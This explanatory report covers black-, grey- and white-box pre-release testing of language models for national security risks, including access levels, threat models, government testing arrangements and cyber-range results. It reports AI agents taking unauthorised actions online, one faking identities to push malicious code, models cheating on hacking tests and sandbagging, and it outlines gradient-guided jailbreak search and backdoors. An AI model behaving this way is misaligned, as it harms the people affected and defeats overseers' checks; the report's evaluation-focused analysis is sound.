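# Choosing Between Black-Box and White-Box Testing of Large Language Models Before Release for National Security Risks

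## What are black-box and white-box tests, and what is a threat model?

Large language models are computer programs that write text, including working code, in reply to written requests. The most capable models can also help with dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or making chemical and biological weapons. Developers, government bodies and independent evaluators therefore test many of these models for national security risks before release. The government bodies include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

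In a black-box test, the testers send the model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see what happens in between. In a white-box test, they can also observe and change the model's internals. The terms come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares a black-box test to judging software without reading or changing its source code. The kind of test a release needs depends on what harm the testers fear and from whom. A threat model is a written statement of those assumptions.

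### How a model turns a request into an answer

Suppose a tester types "How do I get past the login page of this router?" The software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers, and mixes in information from the other tokens, using the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights stay the same between requests, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The intermediate results are called activations, which vary with the request.

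After the last layer comes a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

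An invented example shows why it matters what a tester can see. A model can start its reply to a request with only two tokens, "Sorry", which has a score of 6 and begins a refusal, or "First", which has a score of 2 and begins a set of instructions. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 98.2 percent and "First" 1.8 percent. A black-box tester sees only the token that the software draws, and if that tester sends the request 50 times, there is a 40 percent chance that "First" never appears. A grey-box tester, who has limited extra access, might receive the log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) and could work out the 1.8 percent from a single request. If the same tester also controlled the sampling settings, they could raise the temperature to 2, and "First" would appear 12 percent of the time. A white-box tester could look in the activations that produce the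 scores for a pattern that accompanies refusals, suppress it, and see what the model then writes.

Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the output its trainers want. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. An attacker or tester can also use gradients without changing the weights. Extending the same calculation back to the input shows which changes to the wording would do most to turn "Sorry" into "First", so they can search for a phrasing that defeats the refusal without relying on guesswork.

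### The ladder of access

There are many arrangements between no access and full access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four steps.

| Access to the model | What an outside tester can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test only the commercial product, with its guardrails and its limits on the number of requests |
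| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs before release; read the model's unedited written reasoning; query versions saved during training; query a helpful-only model; switch the input and output filters off |
| Grey-box | See log-probabilities, logits, embeddings and some activations; see how the filters respond; change the sampling method; fine-tune the model on the tester's own data |
| White-box | View and change all activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune with a loss function of the tester's own; inspect the filters separately from the model |

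A tester given a helpful-only model still has only black-box access, although this often causes confusion. Developers use safeguards to stop a model from helping with harm: they train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account. A helpful-only model is a version without the refusal training, which developers give to testers so that they can measure what the model is able to do. It can seem like full access because ordinary customers do not get it, especially when the filters are off as well. The tester with the router question would now receive instructions that the public model refuses to give, but could not see scores or activations, or change the weights. If the instructions were poor, the tester could not look inside the model to find out whether it lacked the knowledge or the question had been badly asked. Drawing out a model's full ability through prompting,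 tools or fine-tuning is a separate task, which evaluators call elicitation.

Papers define the labels in the table differently. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box and count it as white-box only when the tester uses a custom loss function. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines a grey-box investigator as one who has usage logs, prompts and records of the model's actions but cannot see any of its internals.

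The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses these terms differently again, to classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. Under this definition, someone who has downloaded a model's weights but has never seen its training data would mount a "gray-box" attack, even though most AI evaluators would say they had white-box access. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that a model "passed gray-box testing" unless the statement lists what the testers could do.

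Testers also need information and time, two dimensions that Charnock and colleagues add to model access. The information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own evaluations, and the safeguards. For each, they distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For safeguards, minimal disclosure is a list of the measures in place, substantial disclosure adds filter thresholds and performance figures, and comprehensive disclosure includes direct use of the filters and the data used to train the model to refuse. Casper and colleagues call this kind of information "outside-the-box" access, because it concerns how people built and deployed the system.

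The time evaluators get with a model before release ranges from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. One dimension of access can partly make up for another. For example, log-probabilities give a statistically firm result from fewer samples, which saves days. But deeper access usually takes longer to use, so evaluators with only three days would get little value from a large set of training documents.

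Charnock and colleagues bundle the three dimensions into access levels, and suggest the deeper ones for releases that bring larger jumps in ability:

- AL1 joins black-box access to minimal information and at least 20 business days. "Minimal" fits the training data better than the safeguards, since even AL1 includes the design of the filters and figures on how well they work.
- AL2 joins grey-box access to substantial information, again with at least 20 business days. It adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses, and a detailed account of the developer's evaluation methods. It does not include logits or activations, although both belong to the grey-box row of the ladder.
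- AL3 joins white-box access to comprehensive information, including full internal evaluation reports and a breakdown of the training data, and allows more than 20 business days.

### What the tests look for

CAISI's remit is a fair guide to the risks at issue. NIST's page describing it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the centre's new name, while the centre's 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 uses the old one. The centre evaluates capabilities that may pose risks to national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in adversary countries' systems.

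Cyberattacks and weapons are things that a user might do with a model. A backdoor is something that somebody has already done to it: hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One can imagine a coding assistant that writes sound code for everyone except when a file mentions a certain ministry, and then leaves a hole in it. NIST describes how an attacker who controls part of the training data can insert poisoned examples, and how one who controls the weights can plant a trigger in them directly. The tampering can also happen later. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, include attackers who interfere with the model files, plug-ins or software packages on their way to the user. (The phrase "model tampering" has another meaning among evaluators. It is a way of testing, in which the tester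 alters the weights or activations instead of only the inputs, to see what emerges.)

Testers may examine what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or whether it hides behaviour, and each requires a different version of the model.

A capability test asks whether the model, at its best, could carry out the dangerous task or give real help with it. Testers want the helpful-only model, with filters off and extensive elicitation. The serious mistake is a false negative, where the model has the ability but testers don't find it.

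A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and account checks withstand someone trying to get around them, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that induces a model to break its safety rules). The test makes sense only with the safeguards switched on and set up as they will be for customers. It does not measure capability, so a developer could truthfully report that the filters stopped every attack even if the model behind them could write a working cyberattack.

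A test for hidden behaviour looks for backdoors and for sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. It should use the exact weights that the developer plans to release, because a helpful-only version has been trained differently and a clean result on that version may not apply to the released one. Sandbagging also matters for the capability test, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was performing at its full ability.

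### The threat model

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who might use a model to cause harm, what access they have, which weaknesses they could exploit and what obstacles they face. Threat modeling is standard in computer security and has spread to AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, recommends it alongside capability evaluations and incident reporting, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

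NIST describes attackers by their goals, their capabilities and their knowledge of the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft that extends the NIST taxonomy, keeps these categories. Natanzi and Tang give a more concrete list, which ranges from a person who can only send prompts and read the replies to an insider with privileged access to logs, stored data and versions of the model. Between them are attackers who can send very many queries and use each result to improve the next attempt, and attackers who can supply data that somebody uses to fine-tune the model. These types can overlap, and a patient attacker may start with prompts and gain better access over time.

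A list of attackers is not enough to choose a test, however, because the damage also depends on what happens once the model is out. For a decision about testing before release, the threat model has to answer three questions:

1. Which weaknesses do the testers assume?
2. How will the model, and news of its flaws, spread?
3. What can the developer or a government catch and fix after release?

The weaknesses might involve only clever prompts, or they might include fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals or a trigger that a supplier planted.

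Spread has two parts, the release route and the disclosure route. The release route is how others come to hold or use the model. It can be a hosted service, early access for selected partners, fine-tuning by customers, published weights, or theft. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. The disclosure route is how knowledge of a flaw or a dangerous capability reaches the developer, a government, users or the public. A jailbreak does more damage if it is posted on a public forum than if it is emailed privately to the developer.

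Post-release monitoring means watching how people use a released model, detecting misuse or failures, and responding to them. It largely determines which problems anyone can catch and fix.

The same system can have very different threat models. In one, the attacker is a criminal with a paid account on a hosted service who relies on jailbreaks from a forum. The developer can read the same forum, inspect the traffic, close the account and tighten the filters. In another, a foreign intelligence service steals the weights. It can then secretly run the model on its own machines without filters and fine-tune it to remove refusals, and the developer has no traffic to inspect.

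A threat model guides the choice of test through the principle that testers should have at least as much access as the attacker they fear. This principle appears in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which holds that the degree of access should vary with the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether an application has discriminated unlawfully. For the malign use of advanced models, NTIA cites a comment from the research group ARC that auditors must be able to simulate the access of someone who had stolen the model's architecture and parameters. By that rule, a black-box test would match the access of a criminal with a paid account, but only a white-box test would match that of an intelligence service. A tester looking for a backdoor may still be at a disadvantage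 with equal access, since whoever planted it also knows the trigger.

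## Who tests models before release, and what access do they get?

In the United States and Britain, governments test models before release only if developers agree. The European Union has written terms that developers can sign. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research negotiate access with each company. Developers therefore largely decide whether testers get the same access as the attackers they are worried about, and the public often cannot find out what access testers had.

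| Arrangement | Depth of access | Time before release | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five US developers | Not public, but often includes models with reduced or removed safeguards | Not public | US agencies and the developer; CAISI has stopped publishing |
| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | Not public | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | US agencies, which share assessments "as appropriate" |
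| UK AISI's voluntary tests | No published standard | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The institute and the developer; the public sees some findings |
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access, which could mean anything from black-box to white-box | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | The evaluators, the developer and the EU's AI Office |
| Private arrangements with independent evaluators | Often black-box only | Sometimes only days | Depends on the agreement with the developer |

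### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. CAISI can test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By 5 May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

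Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but this alone gives testers only black-box access. The announcement does not mention log-probabilities, activations or fine-tuning, and it sets no minimum testing time. A developer's statement that CAISI evaluated its model therefore does not show whether CAISI could have found a backdoor in it. CAISI can examine Chinese open-weight models more closely because it can download the weights and study the models' internals without permission.

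The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that they would not send to a company's servers. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

The government and the developer receive the results, and the developer may use them to improve the product but does not have to. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI did publish some of its work, including research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue publishing, after reports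 that it had been ordered to stop. Budd argues in his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), that open findings help later researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese systems.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI was still not publishing in November. Two former government officials told the reporter that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre's findings will now be softer on the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and it has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months in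 the job.

NIST still describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, but outsiders have little evidence for judging its tests. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI's tests are worse than UK AISI's, because CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities privately or in classified form.

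### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. UK AISI found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concluded that the president probably could not force developers to submit such models for vetting. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president prioritise defence contracts, support the production of critical goods and collect information from industry, but none of these powers clearly covers taking a model for testing. Ball and Frazier proposed that developers volunteer their models to CAISI two or three weeks before release, so that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could help vulnerable organisations prepare.

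President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It keeps testing voluntary but gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and has its own cybersecurity arm. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Several agencies, including the NSA, develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for hacking ability and decide on a threshold.
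2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models are "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

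A developer can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can still apply the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order rules out mandatory licensing and sets no penalty for staying out. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or trusted partner status.

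A draft in May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the change to 30 days because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a full period would just reach the EU Code's 20 business days. But 30 days is the maximum under the American order, so a developer that offered only a week would still comply.

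The order does not define "access". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), the term could mean using the model through a company-controlled service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving access to test the security of classified networks. The NSA would see only the interface's output if it used the company's service, but could run white-box tests if it had a copy of the weights on government machines. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not disclose whether any developer had yet provided an unreleased one.

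The order makes all access, however deep, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would still attract attackers. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results (what testers found when they attacked the model). Testers would learn more about a model from the answers, even if they still could not look inside it.

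The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. Federal pre-release testing for that danger still depends on the CAISI agreements.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details, and on 3 August a White House official said they had finished. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The benchmark and the thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but the White House had still not released it as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

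Some developers know more than the public does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked to continue A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product, without government interference during model development, and the White House agreed. If those tests involve real users, some people could use a version of the model before government testers have finished testing it.

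The White House also told developers that open-weight models fall outside the programme, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). These models therefore get no test under the framework, although they are the only kind that developers cannot withdraw after release.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would classify models as national security risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. A month later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, along with criticism of the framework from the group Protect Democracy.

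These arrangements may not last long. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. A new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Government Executive.

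### Should the benchmark be secret?

One good reason to keep a hacking benchmark secret is that detailed tests could help criminals judge and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology points out. Another is that developers can train their models on a public benchmark, deliberately or not, which makes a high score mean much less. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95 percent, companies may be training on the test.

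But these are reasons to hide the questions, not to hide how much access the testers had, how long they had or who checked their work. A criminal would gain little from learning that testers could fine-tune a model as well as query it, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model could learn a lot. The senators suggested a public answer with a classified annex, which would separate the two kinds of information.

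The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is mainly concerned with who checks the work. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

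This proposal is more practical than full publication because it allows the benchmark to stay secret. However, it would add time to a process that lasts 30 days at most. The centres also work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who established CAISI, calls for regular checks against safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. Public tests would let researchers and customers compare models, which they cannot do with the NSA's tests. But criminals and developers could also study public tests, which is a particular concern for tests of hacking.

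### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. It has no regulatory powers, but it contributes to regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. No published standard specifies how deep its access goes.

More of its results become public than CAISI's, partly through developers' safety documents and partly through its own disclosures. In August 2026 it reported on tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer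 refused.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the news to Politico and says a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and made it available only to a group of US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access.

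The White House asked for a delay, not a ban, but a delay can harm a pre-release test almost as much. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the developer released the model soon afterwards, British testers would have only the few days in between. With CAISI no longer publishing, the public would also lose one of its few sources of independent findings.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

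The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to giving outside testers a written right to access. Besides the 20 business days, developers who sign it commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model and information about it. The Code also calls for access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Developers report their results to the AI Office, which oversees the rules within the European Commission.

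The Code is vague about what "appropriate" means. The term may refer to best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", which Charnock and colleagues match to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, one signatory could comply by giving black-box access and minimal information, while another gave complete access to its model. The matching is their own interpretation, and they accept that the standards may change. They find a similar gap in AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations that requires "sufficient technical access" but does not specify when each kind of access is necessary.

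A developer may keep changing the model during the twenty business days that evaluators work on it, so the version they examine may differ from the one customers get. This matters most in a search for backdoors, because someone could insert one after the evaluators received their copy.

### What testers get in practice

Evaluators often get much less time than the Code recommends. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. These periods are at most a quarter of the Code's minimum.

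In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often have to share a single interface with other testers, and they reach the developer's cap on requests before they can finish a large evaluation.

Suppose, for example, that four groups share an interface that accepts 1,000 requests an hour. One group wants to run 200 hacking tasks ten times each, and each attempt takes 100 requests because the model works step by step. The resulting 200,000 requests would take 33 days with a quarter of the capacity and more than eight days with all of it. If the group has only a week, it must drop tasks or repeat them less often, and either choice makes it easier to miss an ability that appears only occasionally.

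Evaluators can also receive little information. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance helps an evaluator interpret its own work, but METR would have needed the internal results to check the assurance.

Cost also limits testing. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

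Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks many of these problems arise because the work is voluntary. Developers choose whether to provide their private models, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who protests publicly about a three-day test may worry about being left out of the next one. Even embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company for a time, depend on the company's invitation.

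Some evaluators believe that testing a model just before release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Giving outsiders more time to test the models at the end of development would not have prevented the break-in. Executive Order 14409 allows developers to consult the government about models still under development, but only to find out whether those models qualify as covered frontier models.

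## How well can queries alone measure dangerous capabilities?

Most outside testers get little more than black-box access, but that is enough to answer some questions. For example, testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer network by having it try.

### When the model succeeds

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April 2026, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four partly separate sections, called subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and instructions to attack. It then works alone, using the response to each command to choose the next, until it takes over the network or uses up its budget of 100 million tokens. The testers record how many steps it completes and whether it reaches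 the end.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had taken over the whole network, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The institute also set capture-the-flag exercises, shorter tasks in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

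The testers did not need to see inside the model because they could tell from the network itself whether the model controlled it at the end. A model is unlikely to complete 32 connected steps by luck, so one genuine success establishes that it has the ability.

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor instructions, too few tokens or too few attempts, or it may have been sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The institute was right not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the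 same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have finished at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence that the model had improved.

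Results also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects that it would have done better with more. For a separate set of shorter tasks, the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate its usual measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Testers can correct this kind of underestimate by spending more on computing, without deeper access to the model.

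Deeper access would not fix the main weakness of The Last Ones either. The simulated network has no security staff or defensive software, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The result shows that Mythos Preview can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in. Testing whether it could attack a well-defended one requires a simulation with stronger defenses.

### Harder networks and other models

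UK AISI has since built such a simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

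Twelve successes in a row are much more informative than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, a run of 12 would happen less than 5 percent of the time. But this figure applies only to the network the testers built. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the test measured the model's capabilities without showing what a customer could get it to do.

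Black-box tests can also compare models from different countries. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, shortly before the company was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In another 41 tasks, it had to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, which the best models did in 20 tasks.

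Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, all ten attempts would fail 35 percent of the time, so the testers could easily have reported that the model never finished. Their conclusion that it can attack small and weakly defended networks by itself depends on that one run.

Private evaluators publish similar figures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on the easy challenges and 39 percent on the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

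All these scores depend on what testers count as success. In UK AISI's capture-the-flag tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In an earlier review of 40 public hacking tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution online. Copying an answer doesn't show that a model can hack. Testers with black-box access can catch this by reading the record of the model's commands.

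Biology is less suited to this approach because nobody can responsibly let a model help make a weapon and see whether it works, so testers use substitutes. Models already do better than PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, laboratory instructions and troubleshooting, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, uses written tests that run from general biology to practical problems involving biological agents that someone could turn into weapons. A high score shows that the model knows a lot, but not how far it would help a person who lacks equipment, materials and practice. Examining the model's activations would not show that either. A better method is an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the model. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for such studies until February 2027.

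### What a clean result is worth

Often testers hope to find nothing. They might send a model thousands of dangerous requests to check that it refuses them all. Suppose that each request has a probability p of producing a harmful answer and that the requests are independent. The chance that n requests in a row produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5 percent:

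(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 requests with no harmful answers, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers later send 10 million similar requests, the test result is compatible with about 3,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot establish that. To lower the upper bound to one harmful answer in 10 million requests, testers would need 30 million requests with no harmful answers. Through an interface that accepts 1,000 requests an hour, that would take more than three years.

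The calculation assumes that testers recognise every harmful answer and that the requests are independent. If the grading software misses half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. Ten thousand requests made by rewording 100 questions may behave more like 100 independent requests than 10,000, and the bound for 100 is 3 percent. NIST has argued in published guidance that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, which would make such assumptions visible.

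The most important assumption is that future requests will resemble the test requests. That may be roughly true of ordinary customers, but attackers choose wording that works. A phrase might defeat a model's refusals every time but appear by chance in only one request in a billion. Ten thousand random requests would almost certainly miss it, and the testers would correctly report a failure rate below 0.03 percent. Yet an attacker who found the phrase, or anyone who read about it online, would succeed every time.

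Attackers have tools for this search. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* introduces Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates jailbreaks which work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems. Attackers can also repeat a request. If it has a 0.03 percent chance of producing a harmful answer each time, sending it 10,000 times gives a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. The developer may notice and close the account first, but this protection comes from monitoring rather than from the model.

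Random testing gives a reasonable estimate of how often ordinary use will go wrong, but very little information about the worst that a determined person can find. It is better for testers to search for bad inputs themselves. However, there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so testers cannot try them all, and a failed search does not prove that no bad inputs exist.

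### What output probabilities add

Grey-box access helps with part of this problem. In the example from the first section, a model had a 1.8 percent chance of starting its reply with "First" instead of "Sorry". A tester who can only read replies must estimate this probability by counting. With 50 replies, the typical error is 1.9 percentage points, larger than the probability itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true value would take about 5,500 replies. A tester who receives the log-probabilities can get the probability from one request.

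The saving is smaller across a whole test, because requests also differ from one another. If X is 1 when a reply is harmful and 0 when it is not, and p is the probability for a particular request, then:

Var(X) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

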